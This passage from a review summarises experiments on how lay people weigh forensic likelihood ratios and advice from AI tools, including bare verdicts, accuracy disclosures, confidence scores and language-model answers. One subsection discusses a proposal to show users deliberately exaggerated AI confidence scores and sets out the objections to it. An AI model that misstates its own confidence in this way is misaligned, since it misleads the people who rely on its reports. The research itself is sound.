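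The match was either DNA from a bathroom tap or a shoeprint on the bathroom floor. The expert described it as moderate or very strong evidence, using a likelihood ratio (100 or one million), a random-match probability (one in 100 or one in a million), or words ("moderate support" or "very strong support"). After learning of the match, 24.1% of participants given DNA evidence voted guilty, compared with 9.9% of those given a shoeprint.

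About half of the participants gave their estimates as odds of guilt. They gave more weight to the stronger DNA match regardless of format, but gave more weight to the stronger shoeprint match only when they saw a random-match probability. The table shows their average effective likelihood ratios for shoeprints, after the researchers limited the influence of extreme answers.

| Format | Moderate evidence | Very strong evidence |
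|---|---|---|
| Random-match probability | 1.7 | 11.1 |
| Likelihood ratio | 4.4 | 1.3 |
| Verbal support | 2.0 | 1.4 |

The apparent reversals in the last two rows were not statistically significant, and each cell contains only about 24 people. Thompson and Newman suggest that a random-match probability made the shoeprint evidence seem more scientific, because the expert appeared to have counted shoes, while DNA evidence already seemed scientific without one.

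The researchers also conclude that verdicts followed the strength of DNA evidence in every format, but their statistics support this less clearly. Across DNA and shoeprint evidence combined, stronger evidence led to more convictions only when the expert gave a random-match probability, and this pattern did not differ significantly between the two kinds of evidence.

The other participants ticked one of 17 boxes, running from "impossible" to "certain" in steps of roughly a factor of ten. On this scale, format made no detectable difference. People moved about one step for moderate evidence and two for very strong evidence, so they treated a likelihood ratio of 100 as about 10 and a ratio of a million as a little over 100. On the log-odds line from the earlier section, these averages give a slope of about 0.28, compared with 1 for correct updating.

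The answer scale therefore affected the results at least as much as the format did. People who stated odds had a median effective ratio of only 1.5, perhaps because most of them wrote one- or two-digit numbers. Thompson and Newman prefer a list of boxes, since people may find it easier to tick an extreme answer than to invent one. Morrison and colleagues suspect that people choose a position on the list and would choose the same one if the numbers were different. An experiment could test this by changing the most extreme numbers from 10 million to a billion.

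Format may also matter less when people have more to read. *Current state*, a review of DNA evidence, describes an experiment by Agnes Bali and Kristy Martire in which participants read a full expert report instead of a short extract. The researchers found no significant effect of format on how participants assessed the evidence. Jurors with pages of methods and limitations to consider may pay less attention to the wording of one sentence.

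### Doubts about the laboratory

A person who treats a ratio of a million as 100 seems to under-weight the evidence enormously. But the expert's number covered only coincidental matches, and he admitted under cross-examination that a laboratory error or planted evidence could also incriminate an innocent person. Thompson and Newman asked participants how likely they thought each of these was, and calculated the likelihood ratio that followed from their answers:

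likelihood ratio = 1 / [p + m × (1 − p) + f × (1 − m) × (1 − p)]

This is the earlier formula for DNA evidence with one addition, p, the probability that someone planted the evidence. As before, m is the probability of a coincidental match and f is the probability of a false report. If m is one in a million but p and f are each one in a thousand, the ratio is only about 500.

By this standard, people who ticked boxes gave DNA evidence about the right weight. The average difference, about a third of a step, was not statistically significant. They still under-weighted shoeprints by about one and a half steps, giving them roughly a thirtieth of the weight their own estimates justified. The researchers think that people also judge how credible a kind of evidence is in general, and that television dramas and news reports have made DNA seem especially convincing.

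The participants' estimates were not entirely sensible. When the expert reported a rarer match, they thought laboratory errors and planted evidence were less likely, although he had told them his figure did not cover either. When he said one person in 100 would match a DNA profile, they put the chance of a coincidental match at just under one in 1,000 on average. Comparing people's judgments with their own estimates therefore tests whether their beliefs are consistent, not whether they are accurate.

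### How far people fall short

Morrison and colleagues reviewed 17 papers in which people saw numerical likelihood ratios. Eleven of them tested whether people gave more weight to stronger evidence, and with a few exceptions they did, in every format. Nine compared people's answers with Bayes' rule, and people did much worse on that test. For a ratio of a million, the median effective ratio, meaning the ratio implied by how much people changed their beliefs, was often below 10. Eldridge (2019), in *Juror comprehension of forensic expert testimony*, reports that people in Martire's experiments changed their beliefs over 350,000 times less than the expert intended. Even for the ratio of 495,000, the effective ratio would then be no more than about 1.4.

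No format reliably brought people closer to Bayes' rule. Bali and others presented a likelihood ratio of 100 as a number, as a random-match probability and as a phrase, and the median effective ratio was below 10 for all three formats. Dale Nance and Scott Morris gave some participants a chart that converted prior probabilities into posterior ones. With a presented ratio of 25, median effective ratios were between 4.5 and 9.0 without the chart and between 4.1 and 5.4 with it. In a later study with a far higher presented ratio, the median effective ratio was 7.0 with or without the chart.

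A 2016 study was a possible exception. When participants saw the whole verbal scale beside the number, the median effective ratio had the correct order of magnitude. But the researchers used inconsistent scales for priors and posteriors, and the reviewers could not work out how they had calculated the ratios.

The similarity between 7.0 for a very high ratio and 4.5 to 9.0 for a ratio of 25 suggests that people may hardly distinguish between strong findings. An earlier section mentioned the reviewers' idea that people sort evidence into only two groups, "weak" and "strong", with a dividing line somewhere between 100 and 450. They base this mainly on three studies:

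- In Martire's 2013 experiment, participants gave 450 more weight than 4.5, but gave 495,000 no more weight than 450.
- In a 2020 study, participants responded similarly to ratios of 5,500 and 5.5 million.
- A 2023 experiment used five ratios. Average answers were about the same for 5 and 55, and about the same for 550, 5,500 and 550,000, but higher for the second group.

Eldridge describes studies of verbal scales in which people treated "weak" and "limited" as almost interchangeable, and likewise "strong", "very strong" and "extremely strong".

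The ceiling on percentage answers, described earlier, may explain part of the step-like pattern in the 2023 result. With a prior of 50%, the correct answers for the three highest ratios all round to 100%. But rounding can't explain why ratios of 5 and 55 produced the same average, because their correct answers are 83% and 98%.

Other results count against a sharp step. A 1996 study presented ratios of 100 and 1,000 and found no difference, although the two should fall on opposite sides of the step or very close to it. In a 2018 study, people compared two random-match probabilities, and only 18% wrongly chose one in 100,000 as stronger evidence than one in 10 million. Most people can therefore rank two very strong findings seen side by side, but a juror who hears only one has nothing to compare it with.

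### The prosecutor's fallacy

People often worry that jurors who hear statistical evidence will commit the prosecutor's fallacy and treat the likelihood ratio as the odds that the suspect is the source. Eldridge gives the example of a random-match probability of one in 100,000 in a city with 2 million adults. About 20 people would match by chance. If nothing else distinguishes the suspect from those 20, the probability that he is the source is about one in 21, or 5%, but someone who commits the fallacy would say it is 99.999%.

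The opposite mistake, the defence attorney's fallacy, is to conclude that the match is nearly worthless because 20 other people would match too, even though it narrows the field from 2 million people to about 21.

Estimates of how common the prosecutor's fallacy is depend heavily on how researchers look for it. Nance and Morris counted participants whose final estimate matched the one the fallacy would produce. Thompson and Newman asked people whether fallacious interpretations of the expert's statement were correct, and Bali's team did much the same in 2021.

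| Study and measure | Likelihood ratio | Random-match probability | Verbal support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nance and Morris: own estimate fits the fallacy | 8% | 2% | Not tested |
| Thompson and Newman: accepted at least one fallacious statement | 86% | 78% | 26% |
| Bali's team: accepted a fallacious statement | 93% | 74% | 84% |

The problem is probably smaller than the high figures suggest. Participants in Thompson and Newman's experiment tended to accept whichever false statement sounded most like what the expert had said. The correct and incorrect versions differ only in the order of a few words, so many people may have missed the difference. Training seems to help. In another study, people judged excerpts from real trials, and 69% of forensic medicine students accepted statements containing the fallacy, compared with 15% of criminal justice professionals.

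Researchers can also count an answer as the prosecutor's fallacy when it isn't one. In two Dutch-led studies of fingermark evidence, participants read a likelihood ratio of 5 million and then judged the statement that there was more than a 50% chance that the mark was the suspect's. About 40% agreed, and one of the studies counted this as the fallacy. Morrison and colleagues object that people could have combined the evidence with their own prior beliefs. Someone who began with odds of one in a million should end at a probability of 83%, so it is more surprising that most participants did not agree.

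Beliefs like these correlate with verdicts. In Thompson and Newman's experiment, 32% of those who accepted only the prosecutor's fallacy voted to convict, compared with 3% of those who accepted only the defence attorney's fallacy and 15% of those who accepted neither. The fallacies may have changed their verdicts, but people who already thought the defendant guilty may also have been more willing to accept a statement that made the evidence sound conclusive.

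Experts can try to help people understand a likelihood ratio by explaining what it means. Thompson, Grady and Morrison (2025) tested this in *Does explaining the meaning of likelihood ratios improve lay understanding?* Participants watched videos of an expert who had compared voice recordings and gave a ratio of 30 or 3,000. Some also heard an explanation of the ratio's meaning, including how to apply Bayes' rule.

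Many participants began with even odds, where the prosecutor's fallacy and Bayes' rule give the same answer. Excluding people whose answers could not be interpreted for this reason, 3.0% of those who heard the explanation updated exactly as Bayes' rule requires, compared with 0.7% of those who did not. Answers fitted the prosecutor's fallacy for 13% of people who heard the explanation and 17% of those who did not. Thompson and colleagues did not regard this difference as evidence of an improvement.

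The explanation may have been less effective because its first example used even prior odds, which made the posterior odds equal to the likelihood ratio, as someone who commits the fallacy would expect. It also used a likelihood ratio of 4 instead of the one in the case. A better explanation might work better, but nobody has shown this. The Forensic Science Regulator nevertheless recommends that experts warn briefly in their reports that strong support for a proposition does not make it more likely than not.

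### One medical test, then two

Doctors face the same problem when a test comes back positive. Suppose 2% of the people a clinic screens have a disease, and the test is positive for 90% of people who have it and 10% of people who don't. How likely is someone who tests positive to have the disease?

With percentages, the calculation is

(2% × 90%) / (2% × 90% + 98% × 10%) = 1.8% / 11.6% = 16%

The answer 90% is wrong, though tempting, because it confuses the probability that an ill person tests positive with the probability that a person who tests positive is ill, which is also the mistake in the prosecutor's fallacy.

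Natural frequencies express the problem as counts of people. Of 10,000 people, 200 have the disease, and 180 of them test positive. Of the 9,800 without it, 980 test positive. So 180 of the 1,160 people who test positive have the disease, or about 16%. The counts already reflect how rare the disease is, so readers don't have to account for the base rate separately. Saying "90 out of 100 ill people and 10 out of 100 healthy people test positive" would not have this advantage, because it leaves out how rare the disease is.

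The third method uses odds. The prior odds are 2 to 98, or 1 to 49, and the likelihood ratio of a positive result is 90/10, or 9. The posterior odds are therefore 9 to 49.

Now suppose that the person takes a second test that is equally accurate and makes its errors independently of the first. The odds method needs only another multiplication by 9, which gives 81 to 49, or 62%. With natural frequencies, the person has to follow both groups through another stage:

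| | People with the disease | People without it |
|---|---|---|
| All | 200 | 9,800 |
| Positive on the first test | 180 | 980 |
| Positive on both tests | 162 | 98 |

The answer is 162 out of 260, again 62%.

Each further test adds another stage when working with counts, but only one multiplication when working with odds. Even simple calculations of this kind are hard for many people. In an experiment that Eldridge describes, participants had to use an expert's testimony to work out how many people in a city of 500,000 would have hair indistinguishable from a sample from a crime scene. Fewer than half answered correctly in the best-performing condition, and only about a quarter did in a harder one.

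Eldridge also reports that a two-hour course, developed by the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's research group, improved lay people's Bayesian reasoning, but a court has no time for such a course. Natural frequencies are also harder to use in court because they include a prior. A clinic can count how many of its patients have a disease, but an expert who told jurors how many people out of 10,000 in the defendant's position were guilty would be judging the probability of guilt, which is the jury's job.

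The built-in prior can also mislead doctors. In a specialist clinic where 20% of patients have the disease, a positive result means a 69% chance of having it. A doctor who remembered "180 out of 1,160" (about 16%) would badly underestimate that risk.

### Words, numbers and graphics for risk

How people interpret words such as "likely" and "probable" also depends on what they already believe. In one study that Eldridge describes, people attached a higher number to "probable" when it referred to snow in the North Carolina mountains in December than in October. A doctor who calls a rare disease "probable" may have already allowed for its rarity, so a patient who attaches a lower number to the word because the disease is rare may count its rarity twice.

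People tend to prefer giving probabilities in words but receiving them as numbers. However, they don't always treat the same number the same way. A 15% chance of rain seems low, whereas a 15% chance of a heart attack may seem high. The second reaction can be sensible, because a heart attack is much worse than getting wet and may justify action at a lower probability. Researchers who ask only whether a risk seems "high" cannot tell whether someone has misjudged the probability or is thinking about the consequences.

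Graphics can help if they show the quantity that people need to compare. Fitzsimmons, Sidney and colleagues found that worked examples with number lines made adults more accurate when they compared health risks (*Worked Examples and Number Lines Improve U.S. Adults' Understanding of Health Risks*). The line in Martire's 2014 experiment had no numbers, and 38% of people who saw weak evidence on it changed their beliefs in the wrong direction. The two tasks are too different to compare directly, but an unlabelled line gives people little information about how strong the evidence is.

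### Understanding a number and weighing it

Solving a medical word problem shows that someone can calculate with figures they have been told to accept, but not how much weight they would give a real result. A student might correctly calculate the answer as 16% and still distrust the laboratory. A patient who can't do the calculation might act sensibly once a doctor tells them the answer.

Mock jurors' confidence that they understand forensic evidence is also a poor measure of how well they understand it. Thompson and Newman's participants rated their understanding at an average of 6 out of 7, yet almost two-thirds accepted at least one version of the prosecutor's fallacy.

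A low effective likelihood ratio can also reflect doubts about the source. In the video experiment, participants with a higher opinion of the expert's testimony had higher effective likelihood ratios.

The question that researchers ask can also make participants seem to misunderstand the evidence. Seven of the papers in the review gave a likelihood ratio for whether a trace came from the suspect, but then asked about guilt. Suppose a juror accepts a ratio of 100 for a shoeprint, but thinks there is a 10% chance that an innocent defendant would have left it on an earlier visit. If a guilty defendant would certainly have left the print, its likelihood ratio for guilt is 1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01), or about 9. If this juror reasons correctly, their effective ratio will therefore be about 9, not 100.

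Such innocent explanations cannot account for all the under-weighting, because people also gave the evidence too little weight in studies that asked only about the source of the trace. To find out how much comes from misunderstanding, Morrison and colleagues propose asking each person for their actual posterior odds and for the odds they would get by applying Bayes' rule to the expert's number. Someone who gets the second answer right but gives a lower figure for the first has understood the evidence and decided to discount it.

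## Experiments with AI verdicts and confidence scores

Mock jurors usually hear a number or a phrase that describes the strength of the evidence. Many AI tools give only a label, such as "fraudulent" for a payment or "fake" for a photograph, and the user has to guess how reliable it is. Other tools add an overall accuracy rate or a confidence score for each case.

### Verdicts without a stated strength

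Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, tested how people respond to a bare verdict from an AI. "DGP" stands for data-generating process, here the process that leads the AI to its verdicts. The 377 participants, all US residents, looked at photographs of faces and gave the probability that each person was over 21. They then saw the AI's verdict, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their answer. Either answer could determine a $6 bonus. Each participant judged 160 faces, which produced 60,252 usable pairs of initial and final answers.

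The AI was right about 76% of the faces. Participants' first answers were on the right side of 50% for about 62% of the faces, and their final answers for about 66%. About nine in ten participants would have done better by adopting the AI's verdict every time, but participants left their answers unchanged 79% of the time.

How much participants changed their estimates depended on where they started. When the verdict was "over 21", those who had put the probability at 90% or more changed their estimates by less than one percentage point on average. Those who had put it at 10% or less went from an average of 2.5% to an average of 32%, and those between 40% and 50% moved by about 8 points.

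Bayes' rule predicts a very different pattern. The AI gave the verdict "over 21" for about 83% of the people who were over 21 and 30% of those who were not, so the verdict had a likelihood ratio of about 2.75. An "over 21" verdict should therefore add 24 percentage points to a belief of 45%, but only 4 to a belief of 2.5%.

Kovach and colleagues also fitted the log-odds formula described earlier, which lets people over-weight or under-weight both the AI's evidence and their own. The best-fitting weights were 0.51 for the AI's evidence and 0.78 for the person's own, which counts as automation neglect. But no positive weights can reproduce how people changed their beliefs. A contradicting verdict moved people most when their first belief was near 0% or 100%, while in any model of this kind the change shrinks to zero as the first belief approaches those extremes.

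Two models that make no use of likelihood ratios fitted better. In the contraction rule, a person mixes their first belief with a fixed belief that they associate with the verdict. For "over 21", the fixed belief was 85% and received 30% of the weight. In weighted inertial updating, a person whose belief already fits the verdict does nothing. Anyone else moves part of the way to the nearest belief that does fit:

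final belief = w × first belief + (1 − w) × threshold

In the best-fitting version, the threshold for "over 21" was 68% and w was 0.59. Someone who starts at 80% stays there, and someone who starts at 10% ends at 34%. The table compares the models with what participants did after an "over 21" verdict.

| First belief | Bayes' rule | Fitted log-odds formula | Fitted threshold model | Participants' average |
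|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 7% | 10% | 29% | 32% |
| 45% | 69% | 62% | 54% | about 53% |
| 70% | 87% | 79% | 70% | about 70% |

Overall, the log-odds formula captured 42% of the predictable variation in people's answers, the contraction rule 91% and this threshold model 95%.

These percentages are averages, and individuals differed. The researchers estimate that the log-odds formula describes about a third of participants better than the threshold model does, and 8.5% of participants never changed an answer. An average move from 2.5% to 32% could also come from a mix of people who didn't move at all and people who gave up their first view completely.

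Participants who gave an extreme first answer may also not have been sure of it. The median participant took four seconds to give a first answer, and someone who looks at the face again after a contradicting verdict and notices a mistake has good reason to change their answer substantially. Kovach and colleagues list attention to contradiction among the possible causes, but their experiment cannot separate it from the others. Their re-analysis of radiologists' beliefs, from an experiment covered in a later section, suggests that professionals may behave similarly.

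The figures for Bayes' rule also assume that the AI and the participants made their errors independently. The two agreed on 62.5% of faces, but would have agreed on only about 56% if their errors had been independent, so the AI's verdicts partly repeated information participants already had. This may justify some of the participants' reluctance to become more confident when the AI agreed with them.

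About half of the participants learned that the AI was right 76% of the time, and saw its accuracy for each age group beside every verdict. They updated much as the others did, and their final answers were no more accurate. They may have learned little from this information. When asked afterwards how often the AI had been right, those who had received the figures said 68% on average, and the others said 67%. People who thought the AI was more accurate gave it more weight, so disclosing accuracy could matter more when people's expectations are far from the truth.

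### Telling people how accurate the AI is

Expectations were very inaccurate in an experiment by Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*. The 545 participants read transcripts of *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s American game show in which three contestants claim to be the same person and two are lying. For each of five transcripts, participants guessed who was telling the truth, saw an AI's guess and chose which guess to submit. The researchers selected transcripts so that the AI was right on one, two or three of the five. Half of the participants learned this accuracy rate before choosing.

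| AI's accuracy | Switched to the AI's guess, accuracy hidden | Switched to the AI's guess, accuracy disclosed | Change in participants' accuracy, hidden | Change in participants' accuracy, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% | −5 points | +0.4 points |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | −2 points | +2 points |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | about +10 points | about +10 points |

The switching rates are shares of all transcripts, including those where the participant and the AI had made the same guess.

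When people weren't told how accurate the three AI detectors were, they relied on all three about equally and on average expected each to be right about 60% of the time. Telling them therefore changed little for the best detector, which met that expectation, but reduced their reliance on the other two.

However, participants did not adjust enough. With three contestants, random guessing is right a third of the time, so a guess from an AI that is right 20% of the time is a reason to doubt the contestant it names. If the AI's errors fall equally on the other two contestants, the likelihood ratio is 0.5. Participants who knew the accuracy rate still switched to this AI's guess on 14% of transcripts. The best AI's guess had a likelihood ratio of 3, and participants would have been right 60% of the time if they had always adopted it. They were right only 46% to 48% of the time. Their own guesses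 on these transcripts were right about 37% of the time, but they were about 60% confident in them, so an AI with 60% accuracy seemed no better than they were.

Each AI was paired with a different set of five transcripts, and participants did worse on the weakest AI's set even before they saw its guesses. Comparisons between AIs therefore also reflect differences between the transcripts. This problem does not affect comparisons between people who knew an AI's accuracy and people who did not.

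Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, found a similar shortfall. Their 373 participants judged whether written accounts of events such as car accidents and operations were true, with help from a fictitious AI that was right either 54% or 89% of the time. If the AI is equally accurate for truths and lies, its verdict has a likelihood ratio of 1.2 at 54% accuracy and 8 at 89%. Participants stayed only slightly closer to the more accurate AI. When the AI judged a statement to be a lie, their answers were on average 17 points nearer the truthful end of a 100-point scale than the AI's score with the more accurate AI, and 22 points nearer with the less accurate one.

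Only the better AI did much better than the participants. Its scores separated true statements from false ones with an AUC of 0.90, while participants' final judgements had an AUC of 0.76. With the worse AI, participants had an AUC of 0.57 and the AI had 0.54, a difference that was not statistically significant.

*Effect of AI Performance, Perceived Risk, and Trust on Human Dependence* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a deepfake experiment in which 390 people judged whether faces were real or synthetic with the help of two fictitious detectors. The researchers said that one detector wrongly flagged 3% of real images and the other 30%. If both caught 90% of fakes, a "synthetic" verdict would have a likelihood ratio of 30 from the first detector and 3 from the second.

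Participants accepted 59% of "synthetic" verdicts from the better detector and 53% from the worse one. But another group, who had first read about harm caused by deepfakes, accepted 57% from the better detector and 63% from the worse one. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people who see a high risk prefer a detector that flags too much to one that flags too little. That explanation is doubtful, because the two groups rated the risk about equally high at the end of the experiment. In both groups, acceptance rates differed only slightly between the detectors, although the strength of the evidence differed tenfold.

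Participants who had not read about the harms also accepted "real" verdicts more often from the detector with more false alarms (74%) than from the other (67%). This may be sensible, because a detector that flags images readily may miss few fakes, and nobody told participants how many fakes either detector missed. If the detector with 30% false alarms missed 2% of fakes and the other missed 20%, a "real" verdict would have a likelihood ratio of 35 from the first and about 5 from the second.

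If people receive no accuracy figures, they may judge a source by its reputation. Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, asked 87 students in Osaka to estimate how much of a news article a human had written, then showed them an estimate from ChatGPT or another student. The two sources were almost equally accurate, with average scores of 0.721 and 0.719 out of 1, but participants gave ChatGPT's estimates more weight. As on the Norwegian game show, the sources were too similar in quality to test whether people would notice a difference.

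### Confidence scores for each case

If people know only a tool's overall accuracy rate, all its verdicts look equally strong. Confidence scores can distinguish strong verdicts from weak ones, provided that verdicts with high scores are right more often than those with low scores.

Loconte and colleagues displayed a confidence score with each AI verdict, and report that people's answers were further from the AI's when it was more confident, especially when it judged a statement to be a lie. But participants gave no judgement of their own before seeing the AI's score, so the distance between their answer and that score is a poor measure of how much weight they gave it. Suppose that someone would have answered 60 on a scale from 0 (a lie) to 100 (true), and always moves halfway to the AI's score. If the AI's score is 45, they answer 52.5, 7.5 points away. If it is 5, they answer 32.5, 27.5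 points away. Their answer moved almost four times as far in response to the more confident score, but the researchers' measure would count this as a stronger rejection of the AI.

The difference between accusations and other verdicts is harder to dismiss. When the AI judged a statement to be true, the gap between its confidence scores and participants' answers did not change significantly as its confidence rose, so the answers must have risen with the scores. To explain the difference, the researchers point to people's general tendency to assume honesty and the social consequences of calling someone a liar. A group that judged the statements without the AI would have shown how much of the gap came from people's starting beliefs.

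People were also partly right to be cautious about the most confident scores. The experimenters assigned confidence at random, so a verdict with a high score was no more likely to be right than one with a low score. Even a near-certain accusation deserves hardly any weight when the AI making it is right 54% of the time.

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues compared helpful and misleading confidence. Their 184 participants answered 20 difficult logic puzzles and could change each answer after seeing a simulated AI's answer, labelled as high, medium or low confidence. The AI was right on 10 of the puzzles. In a pilot study, people working alone were right on about 26%.

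The researchers called a label calibrated if it was "high" on a right answer or "low" on a wrong one, and miscalibrated if it was the other way round. After people saw the AI's advice, the share of correct answers rose by 20 percentage points on puzzles with calibrated labels and by 2 points on puzzles with miscalibrated labels.

People kept wrong answers far more often when correct advice carried a low-confidence label. An index of how readily they rejected correct advice was 0.54 with calibrated labels and 6.29 with miscalibrated ones. They also gave up correct answers more readily when wrong advice carried a high-confidence label, and a similar index for that error rose from 0.14 to 0.46.

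This is strong evidence that people follow confidence labels, but weaker evidence about calibration in the usual sense, which is a property of many cases together. The same simulated AI gave both kinds of label to every participant. Eight labels pointed people the right way and seven misled them, so "high" and "low" were almost worthless. A person who believed every label would do better on the eight puzzles with helpful labels and worse on the other seven, without judging how good the labels were.

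Fregosi and colleagues suggest that people sensed the difference, because they rated advice with calibrated labels as slightly more useful (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale). But the two kinds of label always appeared on different puzzles, in the same order for everyone, so the puzzles or the order may explain this small gap.

### Learning to correct misleading scores

The logic puzzles gave people little chance to learn how informative the labels were, but Li and Steyvers gave their 200 participants that chance. In each of 50 trials, participants watched coloured dots for one second, then saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, along with a confidence score rounded to the nearest 10%. They judged whether the AI was right and found out immediately whether their judgement was correct.

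The colours in fact had equal numbers of dots, so looking carefully did not help. The AI was right half the time, so participants who always trusted it or never trusted it would be right 50% of the time. They could do better only by using its confidence score. The researchers assigned each person to one of four kinds of AI.

| Kind of confidence | Typical score when right | Typical score when wrong | Participants' accuracy, trials 1–10 | Participants' accuracy, trials 41–50 |
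|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

Participants with an overconfident or underconfident AI ended up about as accurate as those with the standard AI. At first, participants with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers. By the end, they accepted 19% of its wrong answers and 92% of its right ones.

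Li and Steyvers explain the improvement with the log-odds line described earlier, whose intercept measures general trust and whose slope measures sensitivity to the AI's confidence. After each trial, the person compares what happened with what they expected:

error = outcome − probability the person gave that the AI was right

The outcome is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The person then adjusts both parts of the line:

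new intercept = old intercept + rate A × error

new slope = old slope + rate B × error × log odds of the AI's confidence

For example, a person with the average starting values (an intercept of 0.60 and a slope of 0.69) treats a score of 90% as an 89% chance that the AI is right. If the AI turns out to be wrong, the error is −0.89. The rates estimated for wrong answers from the overconfident AI are 0.46 for A and 0.05 for B, so the intercept falls to 0.19 and the slope to 0.59. This person will then treat a score of 90% as 82%, and a score of 50% as 55% instead of 65%.

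The estimated rates depended on the AI. With the overconfident AI, people quickly lowered their general trust after its errors and became more sensitive to its confidence mainly after its right answers. With the underconfident AI, people raised their general trust mainly after right answers. In all three conditions where higher confidence scores meant higher accuracy, the average slope started between 0.45 and 0.65 and rose to between 2.7 and 2.9.

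Reversed confidence was much harder to learn. In that condition, 44% of participants were right at most 60% of the time over the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other conditions. Their average slope ended near zero, so they had stopped treating high confidence as a good sign but had not started treating it as a bad one. The people who did learn reached an average slope of −2.15. When the AI was wrong, they adjusted their slope about 30 times as fast as the non-learners. Because the researchers had separated the two groups by how well they learned, this difference doesn't explain why only some people learned.

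The experiment made learning unusually easy. Participants received feedback within moments, whereas an investigator may wait months to find out whether a claim was fraudulent, and may never find out about the claims she approved. Participants also had no information of their own to combine with the AI's answer, so they could give the score their full attention.

Participants also did not need to learn how strong each score was. Even the "standard" scores were not calibrated in the usual sense. Based on the distributions the researchers used, an AI with standard confidence was right about 96% of the time when its score was 60%. A simple cut-off was therefore enough, such as trusting the overconfident AI only when its score was above about 75%. A person who always applied the best cut-off would have been right 97% of the time. The results show that people can find a cut-off and move it, but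 not that they can learn to give a score of 70% less weight than a score of 90% when both favour the same answer.

### The case for exaggerated scores

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou argued in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (2022) that if people misinterpret confidence scores in a predictable way, designers could adjust the scores to compensate. According to Fregosi and colleagues' summary of the paper, an AI that appears more confident than it should can sometimes make its users more accurate, because people have trouble interpreting probabilities.

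Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time on cases like the one at hand, and its user has no view of their own. If the AI displays 80%, which is odds of 4 to 1, a user who gives its log odds half the weight they deserve will treat the odds as 2 to 1, or 67%. If the AI displays 94% instead, which is odds of 16 to 1, the same user will treat the odds as 4 to 1 and reach the correct 80%.

Fregosi and colleagues object that users may not notice the gap between confidence and accuracy, and so may accept wrong advice or reject right advice in settings where mistakes are serious and people are accountable for their decisions. Their own experiment does not test the proposal. The exaggeration in the example above keeps the scores in the same order, so the cases with the highest scores are still the most likely to be right, whereas the misleading labels on the logic puzzles put right answers below wrong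 ones.

A more direct problem is that users differ. Someone who takes scores at face value will believe 94% when the truth is 80%, so an adjustment that corrects one person's error creates an error for another. The adjustment may also wear off. Li and Steyvers found that people who get quick feedback learn to discount an overconfident AI, so a designer would have to exaggerate further to keep the effect. Exaggerated scores could help where designers have measured how a stable group of users responds and those users rarely see outcomes, but such users are also the least able to detect a mistake in the adjustment.

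### People who misjudge their own ability

Agarwal and Moehring traced people's weak response to AI predictions mainly to overconfidence in their own information. In *The ABCs of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (2025), Andrew Caplin, David Deming and colleagues examined how such misjudgements affect the benefit of AI help. They introduced the face-judging task that Kovach and colleagues later adapted, and found that AI help raised earnings more for people with low ability. Among people of equal ability, the benefit depended on how accurately they judged that ability.

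Suppose two people each judge 60% of faces correctly and receive verdicts from an AI that judges 75% correctly, with errors independent of theirs. The first correctly gives her own answers a 60% chance of being right. When the AI disagrees, its likelihood ratio of 3 outweighs her odds of 1.5 to 1, so she switches and ends up right 75% of the time. The second gives his answers a 90% chance. His odds of 9 to 1 fall to 3 to 1 when the AI disagrees, so he always keeps his answer and stays at 60%.

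Kovach and colleagues' results fit this account. Participants who rated their confidence in their first answers 20 points higher on a 100-point scale gave the AI about 6 percentage points less weight. The average weight was 34%. In the lie-detection experiment by Loconte and colleagues, people who thought they could outperform the AI departed further from its scores. Both findings are correlations, and some participants may have had good reason to be confident.

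## Experiments with written answers from language models

The tools in the previous section gave a verdict, and some added a score, but a language model such as ChatGPT usually answers in fluent prose without giving a probability. Suppose a tenant asks ChatGPT whether her landlord may raise the rent before the lease ends, and gets a firm "no" and three paragraphs on fixed-term contracts. She has to guess how likely the answer is to be right from its tone, length, detail and sources, although a wrong answer can look just as good on all four.

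### What readers can tell from an answer

A language model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next word or part of a word. Researchers can use these probabilities to measure the model's internal confidence, which readers usually don't see. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared this confidence with readers' confidence in the same answers.

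The researchers tested three models. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 each answered 350 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics and history. For these two models, internal confidence was the probability the model gave to the letter it chose, relative to the other three letters. GPT-4o mini answered 336 trivia questions in a few words. The researchers then gave it each question again with its answer, asked whether the answer was true or false, and took the probability it gave to "true" as its internal confidence.

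In the first experiment, 122 people each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The table shows expected calibration error in percentage points (lower is better) and AUC (higher is better). The "matched wording" rows come from a second experiment, described below.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error: model's internal confidence | 10.4 | 15.4 | 14.1 |
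| Calibration error: readers, default explanations | 26.4 | 29.1 | 16.5 |
| Calibration error: readers, matched wording | 15.0 | 22.5 | 11.1 |
| AUC: model's internal confidence | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| AUC: readers, default explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| AUC: readers, matched wording | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

Steyvers and colleagues call the difference between the model's and the readers' calibration the calibration gap. It was 16 points for GPT-3.5, 14 for PaLM 2 and 2 for GPT-4o mini. The discrimination gap, the same difference for AUC, was between 0.14 and 0.19 for all three. Given one right answer and one wrong one, a reader would rate the right one higher about 60% of the time. Readers who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject did no better than the rest.

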